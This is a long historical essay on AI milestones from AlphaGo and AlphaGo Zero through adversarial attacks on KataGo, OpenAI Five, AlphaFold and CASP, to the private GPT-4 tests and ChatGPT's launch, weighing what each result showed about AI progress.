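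Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that programs would take ten years to overtake people at Go, but other experts expected it sooner. Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, and he was off by only about a year. In an essay published before the Lee match, Brundage pointed out that nobody had surveyed experts properly.

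Brundage's main objection was that earlier programs were the wrong comparison. One or two people had usually written them, and they ran on modest machines. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including some of the world's best researchers, and its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to running neural networks. On a machine with a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than its rivals. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) also stresses that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than earlier programs.

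Elo ratings make it possible to check both arguments. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference *d* between two players' numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the available points in their games, according to Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. In Go, a 230-point rating gap gives the higher-rated player a 79% chance of winning and equals roughly one amateur rank. DeepMind rated its programs by having them play one another and older programs. The last column below converts those ratings into amateur ranks.

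| Program | Chips used while playing | Elo rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo with both networks off | 48 CPUs | 1,457 | −2.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 5.3 |
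| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 7.9 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 12.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 14.2 |

(TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Thinking time was two seconds a move in some of these games and five in others, so small differences mean little.)

Brundage was right about the one-GPU version of AlphaGo, but that version is a misleading baseline. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, more than twice what AlphaGo gained by going from eight GPUs to 176. So a single machine with two GPUs would have been enough to put AlphaGo far ahead of its rivals. Hardware helped AlphaGo a great deal, but only because its learned networks were good. When DeepMind switched off both networks, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone despite having more CPUs. Facebook's program Darkforest also used neural networks and ran on as many as 64 GPUs, but it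 ranked around the level of the better amateur programs.

Brundage's point about staff is stronger. A trend set by hobbyists and tiny teams can predict what similar teams will do next, but not what happens when a rich company hires specialists for the same problem. By early 2015, a forecaster could have known that a company was likely to do this. Brundage had seen an early paper by some of DeepMind's researchers, and predicted that January that DeepMind would make big progress on Go.

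The trend also suggests that AlphaGo was less than a decade ahead when it beat Fan Hui. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Beginners start about 35 ranks below the level that Crazy Stone had reached by 2015, so programs had gained at most about one and a quarter ranks a year. At that pace, the version that beat Fan Hui was about four years ahead. The lead would be longer if the trend were fitted to the last few years before AlphaGo, when progress had slowed.

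Over the next fifteen months, however, AlphaGo's lead over the trend grew towards the decade Yudkowsky had claimed. By the same calculation, the version that beat Lee was about six years ahead of trend, and AlphaGo Master was about nine years ahead while using only four chips. These numbers are rough, because they extend amateur ranks far beyond any human player and because programs that play mainly against closely related programs can end up with exaggerated ratings. But a decade was a fair description of AlphaGo's lead by early 2017, even though it was too large for the result that prompted the claim.

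### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

Brundage had wondered whether AlphaGo could manage without its archive of human games. In October 2017, DeepMind answered with AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its single network produces both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. At each turn the network guides a tree search, which usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the eventual winner, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

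After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, also describes a network with the same architecture trained on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

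AlphaGo Zero's result bore on an old argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance gradually as many companies together built up a large stock of specialised knowledge and components. Yudkowsky expected that a better basic design could let one project move ahead very fast. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the result as evidence against Hanson, since a single laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and its program had improved. Yudkowsky also admitted that reality had been more extreme than either side's position, and that a bet against such rapid gains would have lost money.

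AlphaGo Zero's result is good evidence that human examples are sometimes unnecessary, but weaker evidence about how fast AI would advance elsewhere, because Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are complete, both players see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it. That is a fair point about speed in Go, but it doesn't show that AI would learn as quickly in medicine or business, where nobody can run millions of trials in three days.

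AlphaGo Zero needed few chips to play but a huge amount of computing to train. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, and by a factor of 300,000 between those two systems. Custom chips contributed, but most of the increase came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The progress from 2012 to 2017 therefore depended on much higher spending as well as better ideas.

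### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke Jie, so outsiders never had the chance to look for its weaknesses. The fourth game of the earlier match with Lee Sedol had hinted at one. After Lee's unexpected 78th move, AlphaGo played on for several moves as though it were still winning. A match against a champion mostly tests a program on positions that good players reach, because champions rarely play bad moves on purpose to test how it responds.

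KataGo is a free program that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and is stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it, and gave that program a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, a mistake that a competent amateur would notice.

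People could also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The same strategy worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developers trained it on many examples of the attack, and it learned to handle the original version. But in 2024, members of the same research group tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. For each defence, a newly trained attacker won most of its games against the defended program. The researchers found it much easier to block a particular attack than to make a Go program generally hard to exploit, which they did not manage to do.

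AlphaGo was still better than Lee and Ke at Go as people play it. But "superhuman" described its results against opponents who were trying to play well, and many observers took it to mean that the program understood every position a person would. The difference is harmless in a board game, but it would matter far more for a system that faces people actively looking for its mistakes.

### Dota 2 and the case for scale

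OpenAI chose a harder kind of game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five players control characters called heroes and try to destroy each other's base. A match usually lasts about 45 minutes, players can see only part of the map, and everyone acts at once. OpenAI began with a simplified contest between two players who both used the same hero. On 11 August 2017, at the game's world championship, its program beat Danylo Ishutin, a famous professional known as Dendi, live on stage. OpenAI then let other people at the event play against the program, and they found ways to beat it, for instance by getting its computer-controlled troops to chase them around the map.

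After the win, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and its main donor, emailed the other founders, calling it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during the litigation that led to the Musk v. Altman trial. When Musk sent it, the founders had already been discussing a for-profit company for weeks, because they doubted that donations could pay for the computing they needed. A public victory was a good time to raise money regardless of what they believed about AI, so the email is good evidence about timing but doesn't show that the match changed anyone's mind about what AI could do.

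OpenAI Five, the full five-player system, lost both of its games against professional teams at the August 2018 championship. OpenAI kept training it, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By then it had used about eight times as much training compute as the version that lost, and had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months.

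The match used a restricted version of the game. Dota 2 then had 117 heroes, each with different abilities, and OpenAI Five could play with and against only 17 of them. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams, while 117 allow more than 20 quadrillion. Some items and abilities were also banned. OG had spent years on the full game but had to play an unfamiliar subset of it, the only version OpenAI Five could play. The program also received the positions and health of visible units as numbers, while the human players had to read them from a screen.

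OpenAI followed the match with a much better test. For several days it let anyone play against the system online, under the same restrictions. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Its 42 losses came against only 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. The public games gave OpenAI a failure rate, which the two games with OG could not, and thousands of people had an incentive to find weaknesses. The games still did not test the system on the 100 heroes it had never learned.

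After the 2017 win, OpenAI's staff wrote that self-play could take a system from far below human level to superhuman if it had enough computing power. In April 2019, they said they had chosen Dota 2 because they thought existing learning methods could not handle it. They had expected to need new algorithms, particularly for planning over long periods, and were surprised to find that they mainly needed scale, meaning larger training runs on more computers. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, recalled in a 2025 interview that his colleagues Jakub Pachocki, later OpenAI's chief scientist, and Szymon Sidor kept doubling the number of processors. He said they were waiting for progress to stop so that they could begin the real research, but it didn't stop.

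Brockman's memory agrees with the public statements made in 2017 and 2019, which makes it less likely that he tidied it up after the success. The staff also had better evidence than the audience did. Viewers saw two losses in 2018 and two wins in 2019, which looked like a sudden recovery. The researchers had watched a rating rise as they added computing power, and had compared each new version with older ones in many games. The 2019 system beat the 2018 one 99.9% of the time, so they had good reason to expect a better result against professionals.

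In Dota 2, OpenAI had measured the effect of scale on a game it could simulate as often as it liked. Its program had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, and few useful jobs have a simulator that could provide that much. The results made it reasonable to try much larger training runs in other areas before assuming that a new idea was necessary. But they could not show whether the same approach would work for language, where no final score shows whether a program has succeeded.

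## Protein structure prediction, 2016 to 2021

On 13 March 2016, after AlphaGo had already won its match against Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis walked through Seoul at night with David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo team. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) recounts that a documentary crew filmed Hassabis telling Silver that DeepMind could solve protein folding: "I thought we could do that before, but now we definitely can do it." In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis says the project began roughly the day after the team came home.

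A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids alone should determine the shape. But a typical chain could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many for any computer to try. Laboratories can find the shape by experiment, but by one estimate X-ray crystallography took about a year and cost about $120,000 per protein. By 2020 laboratories had determined about 170,000 structures, while databases held the sequences of some 180 million proteins.

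In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) gave three criteria for a problem that suits AI: an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go has a perfect simulator, because a computer can play out the rules. Protein folding had no simulator that was both fast and accurate, but it had the 170,000 known structures. The lecture came eight years after the decision, so it may be tidier than his reasoning in Seoul. Protein folding had also been on his private list of problems for AI since the 1990s, which suggests that the match strengthened a belief he already held.

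### How CASP tests a prediction

The field already had a very good test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has been run blind every two years since 1994. The organisers ask experimental laboratories for unpublished structures that they have just solved or are about to solve, and release only the amino acid sequences. Research teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, and CASP publishes all the results.

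The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as possible and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains, the score averages four percentages:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) ÷ 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström of their correct position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom.) If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 85. A score around 20 is no better than random, and at around 50 the overall fold is usually right. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the experimental errors.

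CASP also avoids easy targets. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen new structure would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets. Proteins in the hardest group have no detectable relatives among the known structures, so a program can't start from a similar protein and adjust it.

### From AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2

For about a decade before 2014, scores on the hardest proteins barely improved. Researchers then got better at using evolution to infer a protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related proteins are probably close together when the protein folds. Between 2000 and 2014, only 20% of the best methods' most confident contact predictions were correct. This rose to almost 50% in 2016, mainly through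 better statistics, and to about 70% in 2018, when teams applied neural networks to the problem.

DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018, with a system called AlphaFold. Its network predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, while most earlier programs had predicted only whether the two were touching. A conventional optimisation program then adjusted the chain until it fitted the predicted distances. AlphaFold had the best score on 25 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with three for the next team. But AlphaFold matched the accuracy of X-ray crystallography on only about three of the 104 targets.

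Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had also entered the contest, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 times the progress of a usual two-year round, putting it about 1.6 years ahead of trend. He warned against relying on this estimate because the trend came from only three rounds. The runner-up had improved by almost exactly the expected amount. In 2016, academic groups had made a gain about as large as AlphaFold's but attracted little press. DeepMind's result was a real advance, but the publicity made it look more exceptional than it was.

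The team then tried to improve the same design, but after about six months concluded that it would never be accurate enough to be useful to biologists and started again. The new system, AlphaFold 2, uses a single network that takes in the sequences of related proteins and produces three-dimensional coordinates directly. Its attention mechanism learns which sequences and pairs of amino acids to give the most weight. The network feeds its predicted structure back in to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Training compares the final structure with the real one and adjusts every stage of the network to make the prediction more accurate.

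DeepMind's researchers saw the breakthrough a year before the public did. On 21 November 2019, Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool checked the system on about 50 proteins newly added to the public database. Many predictions were within 1.5 ångströms of the experimental structure. She felt sick because she assumed some of the answers had leaked into the training data. She and her colleagues searched for a mistake for several days and found none.

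At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). In Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues' *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021), the organisers report that scores were above 90 for about two thirds of the 96 targets, and that other groups did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four. On the most difficult targets, the trend line for the best predictions was just over 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020.

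John Moult, who chairs CASP, also suspected a leak. He asked the biologist Andrei Lupas to try AlphaFold 2 on a protein whose structure Lupas had failed to work out for almost ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. With the prediction as a guide, Lupas went back to his old X-ray data and had the structure within half an hour.

The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. AlQuraishi's estimate is smaller and more specific. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalls that in 2018 he expected most targets to score above 90 only in the late 2020s, which would make the result about eight years early. He had not written that forecast down, but in 2018 he had published an extrapolation that assumed AlphaFold's faster progress would continue. It put the average score on the hardest targets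 at about 85 in 2022. By that projection, AlphaFold 2 was only about two years early. AlQuraishi had given no strong reason to expect the faster pace to last, so the eight-year figure probably describes his surprise better, but it depends on his memory.

### Whether Go was a good reason to try

AlphaGo's win over Lee was probably only weak evidence that DeepMind's methods could solve protein folding. DeepMind first tried to reuse the reinforcement learning that had worked for Go, in which a program improves by trial and error. This ran into trouble because AlphaGo had learned largely by playing itself, and protein folding has no opponent to play against. The team then turned to supervised learning, which trains a network on examples with known answers and was already the standard approach to many other problems.

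In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis describes AlphaGo and AlphaFold as learning a model and then using it to guide a search through a vast number of possibilities. This fits the first AlphaFold fairly well, since its network's predictions were used to score possible shapes and an optimiser searched for the best one. It fits AlphaFold 2 much less well, because the network produces the structure itself, without a subsequent search like AlphaGo's tree search. DeepMind therefore got its decisive result after moving further from the analogy with Go. Nor could anyone in 2016 have used the analogy to determine whether 170,000 protein structures were enough to learn from. Better evidence came a few months after the Seoul match, when Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago showed that deep neural networks could substantially improve predictions of which amino acids touch.

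The match was still good evidence about the team. It showed that DeepMind could solve a hard problem with a clear score by putting excellent engineers on it for years. Some of the same people also worked on protein folding, including Silver, who co-wrote Senior, Evans and colleagues' *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, which describes the first AlphaFold. Hassabis says that AlphaFold 2 was worse than its predecessor for six months to a year after the restart, and that he kept going because he had seen game projects recover from similar slumps. John Jumper, who led the team, remembered a shorter period of about three months without progress and described it as frightening.

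Outsiders' explanations of DeepMind's success also support this reply. AlQuraishi mainly credited the particular people involved, and then an organisation in which experienced staff worked full-time towards one goal. In university groups, students constantly come and go, and members need to build individual reputations. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought that the other CASP teams together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but split among many competing groups. DeepMind also began with generalists rather than protein specialists. According to the New Statesman (2020), even Jumper, whom it hired for his expertise in protein folding, had a background in maths and physics rather than biology.

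The match was a decent reason to think that DeepMind would do well at whatever it tried next, but it was weak evidence that the company would solve protein folding in particular. "Definitely" was too strong. Still, the project would have been worth trying even with a one-in-ten chance of success, because it began with about half a dozen people at a company that could afford to lose £470 million in 2018, and CASP would give them an objective score every two years.

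IBM's similar move from *Jeopardy!* to medicine went much worse, mostly because of the problem it chose. DeepMind chose protein structure prediction, which had a large public archive of correct answers and an independent test. IBM had neither in oncology. When DeepMind's game-playing method did not suit the problem, the test scores gave it strong reason to change the method.

### What DeepMind did with the result

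DeepMind's presentation at the 2020 conference left out so much detail that AlQuraishi criticised it for falling short of academic standards. DeepMind published the full method and released the code in July 2021. By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built a system of similar accuracy, helped by knowing that such accuracy was possible and roughly how DeepMind had achieved it. DeepMind had also released no code at the 2018 conference and had published the details only months later, but several academic groups had still surpassed the first AlphaFold by 2020.

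Also in July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted structures. It held more than 200 million a year later. In March 2026 Hassabis put the number of users at more than three million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI, with Hassabis in charge. DeepMind also applied AI to weather forecasting, new materials and the control of plasma in fusion reactors. In 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

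These steps took DeepMind further into science than its work on games had. DeepMind also had much stronger evidence for this move than it had after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, because AlphaFold 2 had succeeded on a scientific problem in a blind test.

### What had been solved

DeepMind called AlphaFold 2 "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". CASP's organisers gave their announcement a similarly bold headline, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), but in the text they described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins". In a later paper they added the word "ordered", which excludes proteins that have no fixed shape.

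Some biologists objected to the word "solved" because AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, which play no part in the physical folding of a protein, and because it predicts the final shape without describing how the chain gets there. The organisers replied to the first objection that accuracy on the hardest targets no longer depended much on how many related sequences were available. The second objection is harder to answer. AlQuraishi, who accepted "solved" for single chains, considered the folding process a separate scientific problem that was still open. He expected most of the other gaps, including groups of proteins that work together, to be engineering problems now that people knew a solution existed.

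Later rounds of CASP tested that expectation. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report the results from 2024:

| Task | State of the best methods in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | About as accurate as experimental error allows anyone to measure |
| Groups of proteins | Huge gain in 2022, smaller gain in 2024, probably still short of experiment |
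| RNA, a relative of DNA | Very poor unless a similar structure is already known |
| Molecules with several shapes | Mostly poor |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | Much better than an older method, but often not accurate enough |
| Strength with which the molecule binds | Poor |

AlQuraishi was right about groups of proteins, where methods built on AlphaFold greatly improved predictions within two years. Predicting RNA structures has gone much less well. The organisers think the main reason is a shortage of known structures to train on, and the public database gained only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. That fits Hassabis's third criterion. It also suggests that much of the credit for AlphaFold belongs to the experimenters who spent fifty years adding protein structures to a database.

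### Effects on research and drugs

AlphaFold seems so far to have led to more experimental work, contrary to some early predictions. Kahn wrote that crystallography might become a thing of the past, and AlQuraishi expected demand for it to fall after the first few years. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, and their structures tended to be less like those already known. A predicted shape can make an experiment more worthwhile because it makes the data easier to interpret, as it did for Lupas.

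Their study, from the Innovation Growth Lab, found much smaller effects on output in general. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to it were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers' work as a whole showed no such increase. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. A bigger problem is that productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner. The study tried to match similar researchers but could not rule this out, and it used citations as a stand-in for use. The increase in experimental structures is large enough to take seriously, but the 2.5% increase in papers could easily be noise or selection.

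Hassabis said in the *Scientific American* interview that he liked to think AlphaFold had sped up drug development by a few years. AlQuraishi had expected little effect in the short term. Most of the cost of developing a drug comes later, when researchers test what the molecule does in a living body. AlphaFold 2 also predicted the structure of a protein alone, while chemists usually need to see it with the drug attached.

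The 2024 CASP results support AlQuraishi. Two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, supplied unpublished data on molecules bound to well-known drug targets. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 successor that handles such molecules, placed about half of them accurately enough for a chemist to rely on. Teams also had to rank molecules by how strongly they bind. The best agreement with experiment was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave teams the true structures, so at least on these targets, a lack of accurate structures was not what limited the predictions.

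Isomorphic Labs has also had difficulty turning structures into medicines quickly. In January 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it about $82 million up front and up to $2.9 billion more if it reached agreed milestones. In early 2025 Hassabis hoped to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of that year. By January 2026 the target had moved to the end of 2026.

Another company, Insilico Medicine, got an AI-designed drug to patients sooner. It used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works. Rentosertib can't count as an effect of AlphaFold 2, because Insilico had chosen the molecule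 by early 2021, months before DeepMind released the code.

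## The private test of GPT-4 and the launch of ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

In the second half of 2022, OpenAI privately showed its best language model, GPT-4, to a few people and released a weaker one, ChatGPT, to the public. (A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write answers, essays or code.) GPT-4 changed what several influential people at Microsoft thought AI could do. ChatGPT gave specialists little new evidence about what AI could do, but Google reorganised its AI research in response within five months.

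### Bill Gates's biology exam

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016 and had seen its Dota 2 program and early language models. In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, he recalled doubting that even GPT-3, the 2020 model, could lead to a system that learned from a biology book as a person does and then applied that knowledge. In June 2022 he still thought of the technology as "kind of an idiot savant" and impractical, according to Al Bawaba's *Bill Gates impressed with ChatGPT acing AP test*.

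So Gates challenged OpenAI to get its model to earn a 5, the highest mark, on the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The model had to answer questions it had not specifically trained for. Gates chose biology because he thought the exam required critical thinking as well as facts. He expected the challenge to keep OpenAI busy for two or three years.

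It took a few months. *The Age of AI Has Begun*, an essay Gates published in March 2023, describes a September 2022 meeting at which an early version of GPT-4 got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert scored the exam and gave it a 5. Gates said in the podcast that the model got one question totally wrong, but its other answers were so good that the people in the room kept thinking the mistake must be theirs. The model turned out to be weak at mathematics.

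### What the exam could prove

A developer who chooses the exam can choose one that the model already passes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how much this matters, because it gives grades on 15 AP exams for the finished GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT. Five of the exams show the range:

| AP exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Art History | 5 | 5 |
| Biology | 4 | 5 |
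| Chemistry | 2 | 4 |
| Calculus BC | 1 | 4 |
| English Literature | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4 got a 5 on nine of the 15 AP exams, and GPT-3.5 got a 5 on three. Even with only GPT-3.5, OpenAI could have shown Gates a 5 in art history. If the developer picks the subject, either model can get a 5, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the grade is no evidence that the new model is better. If a sceptic picks the subject at random, GPT-4 has a 60% chance of a 5 and GPT-3.5 has a 20% chance, so the ratio is 3. Gates's choice made a better test than a random pick, because he chose an exam that he thought would expose the weakness he suspected. He had also named the pass mark in advance, which made it harder for him to explain the result away.

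The same grades suggest that Gates should have been less surprised. GPT-3.5 scored a 4, one short of his target, and OpenAI had finished training it in early 2022, before he set the challenge. A later chatbot version earned that 4, but OpenAI found that exam results came mostly from initial training, at least for GPT-4. Gates made his guess without knowing how well existing models would do on the exam. If he had first tested the best one, he would probably have expected a 5 much sooner.

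GPT-4 might also have seen exam questions during training. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, tested it on easy problems from a programming contest website. It regularly solved problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month, so it had evidently memorised some solutions. They also criticised OpenAI's search for leaked exam questions, which took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and looked for exact matches in the training data. The search would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers.

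Memorised answers probably explain little of the biology result, though. OpenAI's search for test questions in the training data flagged only about 1% of the AP Biology exam, and the open-ended questions in its published test came from the 2022 exam, which was written after nearly all of the training data. This is stronger evidence about the finished model than about the evening with Gates, who does not say in his essay where the 60 questions came from.

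OpenAI also knew which exam was coming and chose when to return, so it could practise in private until the model passed. This would be a bigger concern if OpenAI had taken years to return. The published AP Biology score has a related weakness, because OpenAI used that exam to work out how best to prompt the model.

Even an exam with fresh questions might measure the wrong thing. A student who earns a 5 in biology can usually do many related things that the exam leaves out, but nobody can assume this of a language model. Sébastien Bubeck, who studied GPT-4 at Microsoft before moving to OpenAI, said in the podcast that the US medical licensing exam is a great test for people but does not contain the right questions for an AI system. A model can also do well on a test without making the people who use it nearly as good. In a study Bubeck described, doctors diagnosed about 75% of a set of cases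 correctly, doctors who could consult ChatGPT diagnosed 80%, and ChatGPT alone diagnosed 90%.

Outsiders who set their own exam found a smaller improvement. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) describes giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a university exam on algorithms. GPT-3.5 scored 20.5 out of 40 points. GPT-4 scored 24, about the same as the average student. The graders knew which answers were GPT-4's, so the gap is approximate.

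### What the private tests changed at Microsoft

Gates called GPT-4 the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which he first saw in 1980 and which set Microsoft's agenda for 15 years. But he wrote in the same essay that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought us substantially closer to "strong AI", meaning AI that could do everything a human brain can. His view of AGI had changed very little, even though he had changed his mind a great deal about how useful language models would be.

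Bubeck had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this kind could never reason. He brought Gates and Peter Lee, later the president of Microsoft Research, a problem that he thought no language model could solve. Gates suggested trying it on the model that OpenAI had just shown him, and the model solved it immediately. Bubeck said this changed his life. He also had good reason to change his mind, because one counterexample was enough to refute his claim, and a problem he had prepared for his own argument was unlikely to be in the training data. In March 2023 he and his colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on their experiments with GPT-4.

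According to Asia Business Daily, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he always tries translation systems on the poetry of Rumi, and that using GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 convinced him. Like Gates, he had chosen his test before seeing the model. But Rumi's poems have many published translations, so GPT-4 could have learned from those.

The effect on Microsoft as a company is harder to document. Neowin's *Bill Gates is reportedly still very involved at Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report, based on unnamed sources, that Nadella attended the biology demonstration at Gates's home and that Gates then wrote a memo about it. That report dates the demonstration to August rather than September. In January 2023 Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, but ChatGPT had come out by then, so it is impossible to say how much GPT-4 influenced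 the decision.

Microsoft's strategy also predated both events. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Gates that rivals' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). The next month Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Fortune, Gates warned Nadella that he would burn the money. The private tests seem to have won over Gates, an influential critic of an investment Microsoft had already made.

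OpenAI's researchers had less reason to be surprised by GPT-4. They had trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to the results:

*L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* is the model's error at predicting text, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final error accurately from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its computing power. A similar method predicted GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems. Neither forecast covered biology exams, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. But its staff could compare GPT-4 with a measured trend, while Gates had only his impression of earlier models.

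### The launch of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The new part was that anyone with an account could type a question on a web page, ask a follow-up and point out a mistake. The underlying model was at least about nine months old. OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations using the methods behind InstructGPT, an earlier model, with small changes to the data. People wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative replies, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and the chatbot learned to give replies that the second model scored highly. On launch day, VentureBeat covered ChatGPT as one part of the GPT-3.5 series.

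Google had comparable technology. It had announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it as a general product. According to *What Was ChatGPT?*, a Google employee, Blake Lemoine, became convinced months before ChatGPT's launch that LaMDA was sentient, and soon lost his job. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, while two other Google models described in October 2022 scored 70.7% and 75.2%. OpenAI had a clear lead in programming, where GPT-3.5 solved 48% of one set of problems and Google's PaLM solved 26%.

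OpenAI did not expect much from the launch. Its president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it," as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Management had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised tools, and revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on with staff. An account quoted by Willison (2023) says some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days.

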